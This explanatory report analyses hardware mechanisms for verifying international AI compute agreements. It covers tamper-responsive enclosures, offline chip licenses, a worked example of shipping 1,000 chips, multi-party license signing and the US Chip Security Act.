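A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a thin conducting track winding through its walls. Sensors measure the track's resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), which changes if a drill or blade damages the track. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and checks whether they still reflect the same way. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances and rapid changes in temperature.

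How the enclosure responds to tampering matters as much as whether it detects it. In the 2025 overview, the enclosure always erases the chip's secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports, but permanently disabling the chip is optional. Erasing the signing key would prevent an opened chip from passing as intact, but the chip might still compute unless it needed one of the erased secrets to start. Against a state that no longer cares about inspections, only disabling the chip is of much use.

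Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip. The manufacturer could place thousands or millions of antifuses throughout the chip and design its circuits to fail once the enclosure sets the antifuses. This would be hard to reverse, but the manufacturer would have to plan for it when designing the chip. A simpler method, which might suit existing chips, is to charge large capacitors in advance and discharge them into critical parts of the chip. The most experimental method uses nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn on the chip's surface and destroy it.

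A hacker who could trigger any of these responses remotely could destroy all the chips in a data center. The 2025 overview therefore keeps the sensors and the response mechanism entirely separate from the guard processor.

### Protection without mains power

A chip in a crate needs a battery to power its tamper sensors, and the same battery can run the guard's clock. In the interim report's design, the enclosure treats the loss of battery power as an attack, and nearby capacitors could supply the energy to disable the chip.

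This arrangement makes battery life critical. If losing power permanently disables the chips, a shipment left in storage until the battery runs out would be ruined. Petrie and colleagues suggest placing the battery outside the enclosure if it will need replacing, although the sensors would have to stay powered during the change. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power throughout shipment, much as carriers do for refrigerated goods. The supply would only have to run the sensors, so the AI chip could stay off.

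The alternative is to derive a key from the enclosure itself. No two enclosures come out of the factory exactly alike, and small differences in the electrical properties of their walls can serve as a kind of fingerprint. Engineers call such a system a physically unclonable function, or PUF. It could protect a stored chip as follows:

1. When the enclosure is new, the device measures its walls and calculates a key from the result.
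2. The device uses the key to encrypt some data that the chip needs in order to work.
3. When the power goes off, the key disappears and only the encrypted data remains.
4. When the power returns, the device measures the walls again and recalculates the key.
5. If somebody has damaged the walls, the key comes out wrong and the data stays unreadable.

Once the device is running, the same sensing circuit can monitor the enclosure continuously and delete the key if it detects an attack.

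A PUF can't fail through a flat battery, because nothing has to run while the chip is in storage. But it protects only the encrypted data and leaves the AI chip undamaged. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the data is firmware that works on every chip of the same model, an attacker needs only one copy to unlock them all, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Settings tuned for each chip would be better, since a copy from one chip would not suit another. An attacker would then have to learn the manufacturer's tuning procedure.

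Petrie and Aarne also point out that calculating the key may take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A running chip would therefore still need active sensors. At start-up, the key also has to travel through the device's wiring, where an attacker might read it with fine probes. They suggest laying out the wiring so that nobody can reach it without first destroying the PUF.

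For chips that may spend months in a warehouse, a PUF looks like the better basis for protection, with a battery-powered response added where the threat justifies the risk of losing chips by accident.

### How well sealed devices have resisted attack

Most of the evidence about sealed enclosures comes from the small sealed computers in which banks and other organizations have long kept their cryptographic keys. The US government rates such devices under a standard called FIPS 140, whose highest rating is level 4. According to Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, the IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach that level. He and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it. Anderson reports that a later model, the IBM 4765, differed little except that IBM had fixed some of the bugs they found.

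In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them. They mention that an attacker broke an older IBM device, but don't say whether the attack got through its enclosure or exploited its software. The makers reveal little about the devices' physical defenses, so the lack of published breaks may partly reflect how few outsiders have been able to study them.

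The flexHEG researchers seem to have become less confident that enclosures can withstand attacks by states. In August 2024, the interim report said it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, and that the cost of doing so per device was hard to estimate. That cost largely determines how useful the enclosure is for a shipment. A specialist team that needed a week to open each enclosure could unlock about 13 chips during three months of storage, but if it found a method that took an hour, it could unlock all 2,000.

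Cheaper protection has weaknesses too. Petrie and Aarne note that some tamper-evident seals from the Cold War can apparently be defeated. They still think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed, especially as data centers usually have cameras. Their argument is weaker for a warehouse that the owner controls.

O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers have not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI hardware. The radio method is at an even earlier stage, because the prototype cited in the flexHEG reports had been tested only with metal probes.

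### Heat, repairs and false alarms

AI chips are much harder to enclose than a bank's key store because they produce far more heat. The interim report calculates what would happen if 700 watts from a chip of 820 square millimeters had to pass through two centimeters of solid copper. The temperature difference across the copper would be

(700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 43°C

where 401 is the thermal conductivity of copper in watts per meter per degree. If cooling kept the outer surface at 20°C, the chip would reach about 63°C, which is manageable. But Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. Through the same area of copper, that would make the difference 73°C and the chip's temperature 93°C. A larger chip would spread the heat over a wider area, and a thinner wall would help, but a thinner wall also leaves less room for defenses.

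Other designs would carry the heat out with air or liquid. Air could pass through metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Engineers would also have to recalibrate the tamper sensors, because their readings may change as the chip heats up.

Repairs are a problem because a technician opening the enclosure looks much like an attacker. If each enclosure holds one chip, the data center can replace the whole unit when the chip fails. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design, but they fail more often and give an attacker more chips per successful break-in. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight chips would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and one with 72 chips would have a 98% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips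 so that the enclosure could stay shut after a few failures.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms become a problem at scale. If each enclosure raised one false alarm in a hundred years, 2,000 enclosures stored for 92 days would still raise about five. If each alarm permanently disabled a chip, the owner would lose five expensive chips, and inspectors at the next site would have to work out whether anyone had attacked them. Erasing the chips' keys instead would be cheaper, provided the manufacturer could examine each chip and install new keys.

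### Development by late 2026

The published estimates cover different pieces of work:

| Work | Estimate |
|---|---|
| CNAS's security module, developed by leading chip firms | 18 months to 4 years |
| Adding a built-in guard to all leading AI chip designs | 1 to 4 years |
| Replacing older chips in frontier AI development after that | 2.7 to 3.9 years |
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing hardware | 2 to 10 person-years, with results in 1 to 3 years |
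| Open design for a guard processor | 10 to 40 person-years |

All but the first are from Petrie and Aarne, who took the replacement time from the research institute Epoch AI. They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for major data center construction. By their figures, built-in guards could not be ready by then. Even if chipmakers had started in April 2025, guarded chips would not have replaced the older ones until sometime between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

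For this reason, they recommended a $10 million to $100 million project to add guards to existing types of hardware. It would begin with a tamper-evident enclosure and give tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because they expected companies to develop tamper resistance anyway to protect their AI models from theft. The first product would therefore help inspectors catch a covert cheater but would not stop a state that had openly abandoned an agreement.

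ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the 2025 reports. The interim report described an early effort to build an open-source prototype from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. It said the prototype would not meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could monitor a chip's power use, which is much easier than blocking an unlicensed chip or surviving an attack on its enclosure.

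Larger commitments were still mostly proposals. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommended a publicly funded research program. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the US Chip Security Act would allow the government to require anti-tamper features within two years if it considered them appropriate. By October 2026, no chipmaker appeared to have announced a leading AI chip with a licensing guard and a tamper-responsive enclosure, and large-scale deployment in 2027 looked very unlikely.

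## A worked shipment: what withholding licenses prevents and what it proves

In this invented example, a shipment contains 1,000 AI chips, each as fast as an Nvidia H100, in 125 servers of eight chips. Workers unplug the servers at site A on day 0. A truck takes ten days to bring them to a warehouse, where they stay for 60 days, and they arrive at site B on day 70. The issuer sends no licenses after departure. The parties to an agreement want the chips to stay idle the whole time, but the owner may want to unload them at a rented hall and use them.

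If nothing prevented their use during the journey, the chips could do 1,000 × 70 × 24 = 1.68 million chip-hours of work, where a chip-hour is one chip running at full speed for an hour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By its figures, 1,000 H100s working together would reach that limit in 11.7 days. Over the full 70 days, the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

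### How long the chips could run

Without a bypass, a chip can run no longer than its residual allowance, including any stored licenses, and never longer than the journey. If R is the residual allowance and J is the length of the journey, the limit for each chip is

min(R, J)

The limit for the shipment is the sum of the limits for its chips. It can be anything from zero to the full 1.68 million chip-hours, depending on the design and on what the owner had at departure.

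Under Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the meter clears when workers unplug the chips. If the owner has saved two 6.8-day licenses for each chip, the chips could run for 13.6 days, enough to cover the ten-day drive or almost a quarter of the stay in the warehouse. That comes to about 327,000 chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just enough to exceed the limit in the draft treaty.

Suppose instead that each license ends on a date, seven days after the issuer signs it, and that the owner has no licenses with later dates. If the issuer renews different chips on different days, each chip leaves at a random point in its term. The average chip has 3.5 days left, which gives the shipment 84,000 chip-hours. About 714 chips could still run after two days, and 286 after five. The falling number of chips would be awkward for a training run, which normally spreads its work over a fixed set. If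 the owner managed to renew every license just before departure, all the chips could run for the full week, giving twice as many chip-hours.

If the chips' clocks keep accurate time, every license expires by day 7, and the owner would have to divert the truck to use the remaining licensed hours. If the clocks stop when the chips lose power, the owner can save those hours and use them at the warehouse.

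In the main 2025 design, each restart requires a reply to a new nonce, so no license remains usable after the power goes off. If somebody kept the chips switched on, daily licenses and held-back replies might allow two days of work. The owner could gain much more by disguising the shipment's license requests as requests from an approved site. Suppose the same owner has 20,000 chips at such a site, and the issuer signs 5% more licenses than those chips need, to allow for restarts. The spare licenses would be enough for 1,000 chips. Since the nonces do not identify the chips, the owner could license the whole shipment for all 70 days while the issuer believed it was sending the shipment no licenses.

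The result is very different if the flexHEG guard requires a new license every three months, the interval Petrie and colleagues used as an example for firmware updates. An owner who renewed every chip on day 0 could run them all until they reached site B, and withholding further licenses would have no effect. If the renewal dates were spread evenly over 90 days, 222 chips could run for the whole journey, and the average chip could run for 43 days.

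| Design | What the owner has at departure | Average running time per chip | Chip-hours for the shipment | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 firmware | Two saved 6.8-day licenses per chip | 13.6 days | 327,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Seven-day dated licenses | One license per chip, at a random point in its term | 3.5 days | 84,000 | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| Nonces, with the power off | Nothing usable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
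| Nonces, with the power kept on | A full daily license and one held-back reply per block | 2 days | 48,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Guard with a three-month interval | Renewal dates spread over 90 days | 43 days | 1.03 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| No license check | No restriction | 70 days | 1.68 million | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |

These figures are maximums. The operation counts are based on chips running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, as in Scher and colleagues' estimates. A network assembled in a hurry would probably do worse.

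If a customs dispute kept the servers in the warehouse for another four months, the figures for the firmware design, the dated licenses and the nonces would not change. Chips without a license check could run for 4.56 million chip-hours by then, almost three times as many as before. Withholding licenses therefore prevents the most use when a shipment is delayed or disappears, provided the residual allowance was small to begin with.

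### Before the chips leave site A

The draft treaty requires at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips. An international technical body would have to approve the transfer, could require custody records, and would let inspectors watch. It could make an exception for emergencies, but would check afterwards that the transfer had happened as reported.

Fourteen days happens to be just longer than two 6.8-day licenses last. If the issuer stopped sending licenses when it received the notice, a chip that worked continuously would use up both before departure. But the owner might leave some chips idle during those two weeks to save their licenses. The issuer therefore needs a way to cancel licenses and to confirm that it has worked. A departure procedure might run as follows:

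1. The owner gives the issuer a list of the 1,000 chips, and the issuer stops their ordinary renewals.
2. Inspectors examine a sample of the chips for physical tampering. They also send every chip a nonce, and the chip replies with a signed report of its identity, its firmware version and the last license it used.
3. The issuer freezes the chips' identities, which means that it refuses every later request made in their names.
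4. The owner uses up or cancels all remaining licenses, and each chip signs a second report to confirm this.
5. Workers disconnect the servers from all power, including backup batteries, while inspectors watch.
6. Inspectors seal the crates, photograph the seals and record their numbers.

How the owner cancels the licenses depends on the design. In the firmware design, the issuer can sign one last license that has a higher number and allows only one cycle. Dated licenses have to expire before workers unplug the servers. With guards, the issuer can shorten the renewal interval to a day, check that every guard has installed the change, and wait for the day to pass. If the design uses random nonces, cutting the power cancels the licenses.

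The freeze should come before the cancellation. Otherwise, the issuer's staff could approve a routine request between the two steps, which would give the owner a usable license again and make the second report out of date. The freeze should also cover any automatic system that signs renewals, since nobody may be checking individual requests when a million chips renew every day.

The main nonce design doesn't identify chips, so the issuer could freeze licenses for particular chips only if each request included an authenticated chip ID. Without IDs, the issuer could only reduce the owner's spare licenses until the servers reached site B. In the example, even a cut from 5% to 0.5% would leave enough spare licenses for 100 chips, and it might stop some approved chips if there were more restarts than expected.

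The inspection at site A is necessary because a bypass may predate the shipment. Someone who altered the chips a year earlier could follow the whole procedure, including loading the cancelling license and having the inspectors seal the crates, and the chips would still run once unpacked.

### When the chips reach site B

The inspectors at site B need to establish that these are the same chips, in the same condition, and that their license checks still work. They could proceed as follows:

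1. Compare the seals with the photographs before anybody opens the crates.
2. Count the chips and match their serial numbers with the list.
3. Connect the power without loading a license, and send each chip a new nonce.
4. Compare each chip's signed report with its last report from site A.
5. Choose a random sample of chips and examine them for physical tampering.
6. Tell the issuer which chips have passed, so that it can unfreeze them.

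A chip can respond in step 3 only if the license check blocks its computing circuits but leaves its identity and reporting functions working. Designers would have to design the check this way. Otherwise, the issuer would have to license each chip before inspectors could find out whether it should get one.

In the firmware design, the last license number in the new report should be that of the license that canceled the others. A higher number would mean the chip received another license after the cancellation, and a lower number would suggest that somebody restored an old copy of the chip's memory. If the chip also counts its starts, that count should have risen by exactly one.

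*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests having chips log when they gain and lose power. The suggestion is meant for installed chips, whose owners would have to explain any period when a chip was off, because someone might have switched it off to tamper with it. In a shipment, the chips should be off from day 0 to day 70, so the owner would instead have to explain any time when they were on.

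The number of chips inspectors must physically examine depends on how few altered chips they want to detect. For newly made devices, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one in a thousand in great detail, which they calculate would have a 63% chance of catching somebody who slipped in 1,000 altered devices. At that rate, inspectors would test only one chip in this shipment of 1,000. If they examined 100, they would have a better than 99% chance of choosing at least one altered chip if there were 50, but only 65% if there were ten. They would need to examine about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding one of the ten. These figures assume that inspectors recognise any altered chip they examine.

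Some chips may arrive broken. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. The rule makes sense here because an owner could falsely report a chip as broken, or might have damaged it in a failed bypass attempt. The issuer should keep the identities of broken chips frozen, along with those of any chips that fail to arrive.

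The freeze on missing chips is an advantage over ordinary bookkeeping. If inspectors count 985 chips at site B, they know that 15 are missing but may not know where. Without finding the missing chips, the issuer can refuse to license them for as long as necessary. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest disabling chips that turn out not to be where their owner registered them.

### Why a refusal to run is weak evidence

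Inspectors at site B could load a program on the unlicensed chips and see whether they refuse to run it. A chip that ran it would almost certainly have a faulty or bypassed license check. This test isn't enough on its own, but it is worth a few minutes because it might catch a careless attacker.

A refusal shows much less, because a chip could refuse after several quite different journeys:

- It stayed in its crate and has no license.
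- Somebody ran it on a saved license until the license was used up. The check worked correctly, and it is working correctly now.
- Somebody bypassed the check and later restored the original firmware.
- Somebody installed altered firmware that imitates a refusal until it receives a secret command.

Imitating a refusal is easy, because the altered firmware only has to print an error message and do nothing.

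Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance that the owner altered ten of the 1,000 chips. Unaltered chips won't run when tested, and neither will chips with a well-made bypass, so the estimate stays at 10% when all 1,000 fail to run. If the inspectors then physically examine 100 chips and find nothing, the estimate falls to just under 4%, because they would have had a 65% chance of finding an altered chip if ten had been altered.

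A signed report is harder to fake than a refusal, as long as the attacker has not extracted the signing key and the altered firmware is measured by something other than itself.

### From no permission to no use

When the servers reach site B, the issuer can show that it signed no licenses for the 1,000 chips in 70 days. If its records are complete, they show that nobody had new permission to run the chips. The other parties need to know several more things to conclude that nobody ran them.

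| What the parties need to know | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The issuer signed nothing for these chips under any name | Complete signing records, and requests that identify the chip |
| No usable license remained at departure | The chips' second signed reports from site A |
| Nobody else signed a license | Protection of the issuer's key, and unchanged license numbers at site B |
| The license check worked throughout | Signed firmware reports, intact seals and physical inspection |
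| The chips at site B are the ones that left site A | Serial numbers, and replies signed with each chip's own key |

If the license check failed at any point, the issuer's records can't show whether the chips were used. The licenses also no longer limit how long the chips could have run, and the chip-hours the owner gains depend on how quickly the bypass spreads. Suppose the owner starts bypassing the check when the servers reach the warehouse on day 10. A firmware bypass that works on every chip at once would allow 1.44 million chip-hours before day 70. A laboratory that had to alter the chips by hand, at one a day, would get about 42,000, half the average number of chip-hours left on the seven-day licenses.

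Inspectors could probably detect the slower attack at site B, because it would leave about 60 altered chips and a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. The firmware bypass might leave no physical trace. For a shipment like this one, firmware flaws therefore seem a greater danger than laboratory attacks, unless the laboratory can work much faster than one chip a day.

Even when nothing goes wrong, a safeguard may provide prevention or proof but not both. A license check might keep every chip idle, but a rival state that had no opportunity to examine the chips might still suspect that somebody had used them. Inspectors sitting beside a sealed crate provide good proof that the ordinary chip inside is idle, although the chip has no lock. A tamper-proof counter of running time would give proof without prevention, because it would reveal six weeks of forbidden work only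 after it was finished.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) point out that tamper-proof hardware could both prevent misuse and prove compliance. If a lock makes it impossible to use a chip for a violation, the parties can verify compliance by confirming that the chip has the lock. The difficulty is making the hardware tamper-proof. For less secure hardware, they want a secure boot that nobody can discreetly disable, with random inspections for tampering. This would prove misuse more reliably than it would prevent it.

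Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion about whether countries could do without a registry of chips. They think countries could conceivably do so only if every device is perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism always blocks violations, and nobody is worried about chips that lack it. They consider these conditions very unlikely when countries first rely on the technology. The parties could rely on withheld licenses alone for this shipment only under much the same conditions.

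In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare the two tasks to taxation. Employers withhold tax from wages before workers receive them, and auditors later check for cheating. Offline licensing is like the withholding, and inspections and custody records are like the audit. The paper warns that "enforcement without verification invites covert circumvention". The analogy is good, except that a tax office can recover unpaid tax. If an owner trains a forbidden model in a rented hall, the inspectors at site B cannot undo the training, and the owner can hide a copy of the model.

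How much proof the parties need also depends on how much computing worries them. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses equivalent to thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Running one shipment's 1,000 chips for 70 days would fall below that, but several such shipments together might not. Scher and colleagues want to monitor every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and three of the shipment's 125 servers would together exceed that limit.

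### What seals and inspections add

An inspector can check a seal at the end of the journey to learn whether anyone opened the crate along the way. If the seal is intact on day 70, and nobody could have replaced it, then nobody opened the crate. This holds even if the chips' license check has a flaw. Aarne and Petrie recommend highly secure tamper-evident packaging for moving devices and components between factories, and the same packaging would suit chips on their way to a monitored site.

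Sealing 125 servers would be a small job compared with what inspectors already do. Scher and colleagues quote figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites and materials, of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. But a fresh seal does not show that the right chips are inside the crate, so inspectors also have to check the chips at both ends of the shipment.

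Inspectors who check the seals on day 70 may discover a broken one two months too late, although an intact seal is reassuring. Visits to the warehouse can shorten the delay. Suppose inspectors come without warning on four randomly chosen days out of the 60, and the crates have no seals. If the owner takes the servers away for 14 days to use up two saved licenses, the inspectors have a 67% chance of arriving while the servers are missing. If the owner takes them for only three days, the chance falls to 19%.

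The license limit and the visits therefore support each other. A small residual allowance restricts the owner to short runs, which inspectors might miss. An owner with a bypass could attempt a long run, but inspectors would probably visit during it. If the crates are sealed, even a short run would leave evidence for the next visit.

Cameras could watch the warehouse between visits. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant cameras for installed clusters, and note that the pictures must not reveal what the chips are computing. That is hardly a concern in a warehouse, where the chips should be idle. However, Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could stage a remote video inspection or use AI to fake the feed. On-site inspections are more reliable, but they are expensive enough that she would reserve them for high-risk exports.

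Avellar says that location checks based on communication delays, like the one Nvidia demonstrated, offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. An unplugged chip cannot reply, and a chip running secretly in a rented hall would not reply either, because its owner would keep it off the internet. A missing reply is therefore consistent with both storage and secret use. The check becomes useful again at site B, where the chips are supposed to be online.

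Outside surveillance would probably not find the rented hall. The chips would draw about 700 kilowatts, a large load for a warehouse but a small one for a data center. Scher and colleagues consider satellite images only somewhat useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100s, and electricity monitoring helpful only for clusters of 10,000 or more. For clusters of 1,000, they expect to rely more on sales records, black-market monitoring and inspections.

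Their draft treaty would require 1,000 chips in one place to be kept in a declared and monitored facility even if they were not connected to one another, so the warehouse holding this shipment would need monitoring too. If other methods could not give enough assurance about how chips were being used, the draft would require the chips to be switched off, with inspectors or another approved mechanism continually confirming that they stayed off. A withheld license might eventually qualify as such a mechanism, but Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for remote monitoring and expect to need people on site, at least at first.

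Seals and visits add little against a state that has openly left the agreement, but if a state still wants to appear compliant, the risk of discovery at site B may deter it more than the license lock does.

### Chips that never had a lock

Withholding a license has no effect on a chip that doesn't check for one. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 chips missed the firmware update. Even if the issuer froze all 1,000 identities, those 300 could still run for the whole journey, for a total of 504,000 chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than the entire shipment could do on two saved licenses per chip.

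The issuer's records would look the same for both groups, since it would have signed nothing for either. A party that saw only those records might wrongly conclude that all 1,000 chips had been unable to run. This is why the signed firmware reports at site A have to cover every chip, not just a sample.

For some years, many or all of the chips that states want to move may lack a lock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that parties relying on high-tech verification would have to ensure that chips have the correct mechanisms and enough tamper protection. This might require rival states to evaluate one another's chip designs and test finished chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of AI chips without a flexHEG guard, and hope that manufacturers could recall and retrofit some of them. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years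 once secure mechanisms exist, if governments are already tracking the chips.

Until then, people and seals have to secure the unlocked chips. In its *Summary* (2026) of *Mechanisms to Verify*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a low-tech option in which international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and examine them for tampering. For transport, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to accompany all major transfers. If there were too few inspectors to guard the whole shipment for 70 days, it would make sense to send the 300 unlocked chips straight to site B under escort and leave the other 700 in the warehouse.

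## Who would hold the keys: the American debate and the treaty proposals

In the worked example, the parties had to trust the issuer as well as the owner. Whoever holds the private key that signs licenses can keep a chip running or let it stop, so an agreement that relies on withholding licenses needs rules about who holds that key. American lawmakers have hardly had to face this problem yet, because the bill closest to becoming law as of December 2026 would track exported chips without locking them.

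### When one issuer holds the key

A thief who copied the key could license every chip that accepts its signatures. If the owner of the 1,000 chips in the example obtained a copy, the whole shipment could run for 70 days. The issuer's records would still show no licenses, because the thief's signatures would not be in them.

If a fire destroyed the only copy of the private key, the issuer could not sign new licenses, and chips would stop as their existing licenses ran out. With seven-day licenses, they would all stop within a week. For chips that store the issuer's public key in firmware, the chipmaker could publish an update with a new one. Petrie's 2025 off-switch has the public key in its wiring, so losing the private key would make those chips permanently useless. The issuer can keep backup copies of the private key, but each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

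Temporary failures are more likely. If the issuer's computers went down for two days, about 29% of chips on seven-day licenses would stop before the service returned. The issuer could avoid this by renewing each license halfway through its term, so that every chip had at least three and a half days left. The average chip would then have 5.25 days left instead of 3.5. If the issuer stopped renewals only when the shipment left, 1,000 chips could run for 126,000 chip-hours on the way instead of 84,000. Renewing early to protect against outages therefore makes withholding a license less effective, unless the issuer cancels the remaining licenses before departure.

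Choosing the issuer is also a political problem. Suppose two rival states agree to move their chips to monitored sites, and each issues licenses for its own chips. The first state can show the second that its official records contain no licenses for a shipment, but it could have signed some in secret. If the second state issued the licenses instead, it would know whether it had signed any, but it could also shut down the first state's data centers during a dispute.

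### Signing by several parties

One answer is to require signatures from several parties. The chip could store a public key for each party and count the valid signatures on a license. Or each party could hold a share of one private key, and they could combine their shares to produce a single signature without any of them holding the complete key. The second method is simpler to implement on the chip, which still checks only one signature.

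If a license needs approval from m of n parties, any m of them can issue one and any n − m + 1 can block one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising m makes unauthorized licenses harder to obtain but legitimate ones easier to block.

The table shows the effect for five parties if each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, each party is unable to sign 1% of the time, and these failures are independent.

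| Signatures needed | Parties who can block a license | Chance a year that a thief gets enough keys | Time a year when too few parties can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from a single issuer | 1 | 1% | 3.7 days |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 4.9% | Almost none |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 | 5 minutes |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 18 days |

Real failures would not be fully independent. If all five parties bought the same signing device, one flaw in it might expose every key. The table also leaves out deliberate refusals, which are probably the greater danger among rivals.

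With a majority rule, no single state can stop the others' chips, but three of the five parties could license a shipment without telling the other two. A state could rule this out only if it trusted two of the others not to sign. If every party has a veto, a state needs only its own records to rule it out. If it signed nothing for the 1,000 chips, nobody with legitimate keys could have licensed them.

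A veto therefore gives much better assurance for chips in transit, but it lets any rival shut down chips at work in a data center. An agreement could use both rules. Ordinary renewals might need three signatures of five, while the license that cancels a chip's allowance before departure could also switch the chip to a mode that requires all five. The states would still need a way to settle disputes at the new site, or one of them could refuse to sign and leave 1,000 approved chips locked. For example, three signatures might be enough again once inspectors had certified the chips' arrival, although the chips would need a secure way to check that certificate.

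Joint signing works less well if the parties cannot examine what they sign. A million chips of Petrie's 2025 design would need thousands of signatures a second, so each party would have to run an automatic system connected to a network. An attacker could try to trick these systems without stealing any keys. Parties that sign dated licenses once a month could keep their keys offline and have staff check each batch against the list of chips in transit.

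None of this helps if someone steals the manufacturer's firmware key, because a thief could use that to remove the license check altogether.

### Separate keys and emergency licenses

A chipmaker could also limit the damage by giving each batch of chips its own issuer key. If a million chips were divided into 100 batches, a stolen key could license only 10,000 chips, and losing a key would stop only 10,000. The keys would have to be stored in different places, since a thief could take all 100 from a single vault. If the public key were built into the chips' wiring, the manufacturer would have to change the wiring between batches or add a small memory for the key.

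The issuer might prepare emergency licenses in advance for outages. Each could be valid for one chip for three days, and inspectors could keep the files in a sealed safe at the data center. Because these licenses would be a stockpile, the issuer would have to cancel them for any chip about to leave. If it forgot to cancel them for the example shipment and the owner obtained the files, the chips could do 72,000 chip-hours of work.

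Emergency licenses of this kind are impossible if each license must match a fresh nonce. Chips that require this would need a backup signing service, run by different people in a different place. The backup would also need a list of frozen chips, or an owner could use it to get licenses that the main issuer had refused.

### Treaty proposals that rely on renewal

The "Compute Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would let a national regulator or a treaty body halt large training runs around the world. This authority would limit the number of arithmetic operations and license each chip to perform a share of that number. Renewals could normally be automatic, but the authority would refuse them if, for example, somebody had moved a chip to a prohibited country or a buyer had lost its approval. In a general pause, it would stop renewing licenses for large training runs.

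How quickly withholding licenses would stop the chips depends on the licenses already issued. If each covered 30 days of continuous work and the renewal dates were evenly spread, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the authority stopped issuing licenses. If the licenses limited only the amount of work, idle chips would also keep their unused allowance for later. The proposal also allows for time-limited licenses, which could prevent this by expiring on a fixed date. An authority that wanted to be able to pause chips quickly would have to issue small or short licenses, and would then need to renew them very reliably when no pause was in effect.

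The paper acknowledges that a firmware check would have low resistance to tampering, and identifies forged licenses as a key risk. It cites Intel On Demand as a precedent, which is a reasonable comparison for unlocking a feature but not for renewal, since On Demand licenses do not appear to expire. It does not specify who would hold the license key, although a national regulator and a treaty body would give other states very different assurances. For a separate lock on finished AI models, the paper suggests that several parties might have to authorize a release jointly, an arrangement that would also suit operating licenses.

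*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also proposes that AI chips could require periodic authorization. Part of the proposal's purpose is to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A single government could issue the licenses for that purpose, because it does not need to convince a terrorist group that it has signed no secret ones. If it used the same system to limit its own computing under a treaty, its rivals would want to share control over signing the licenses.

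### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main proposal in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), is less ambitious. Within 180 days of becoming law, the version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location before anyone exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. Anyone with a government license to export such chips would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. This version puts the reporting duty on license holders, although press accounts, such as The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*, describe both duties as falling on chipmakers.

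The original bill neither requires nor prohibits a lock on chips. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to study further security measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. This wording is broad enough to cover remote disabling. If the Secretary considered a measure appropriate, exported chips would have to include it within another two years. The study would also have to estimate what it would cost to defeat each measure on a large scale, which states would need to know before relying on a license check.

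A later version, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, moved further from requiring a lock on chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would add chip security measures to the annual defense bill. It omits the study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and it accepts on-site audits as an alternative to electronic location checks. It also states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

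That clause means that this law would not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it is not a ban. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers, though it is less clear whether those would be enough to require a kill switch.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of exported chips | Every covered chip needs a location check | Location checks, audits or other reliable methods |
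| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required from holders of export licenses | The final rule may require them |
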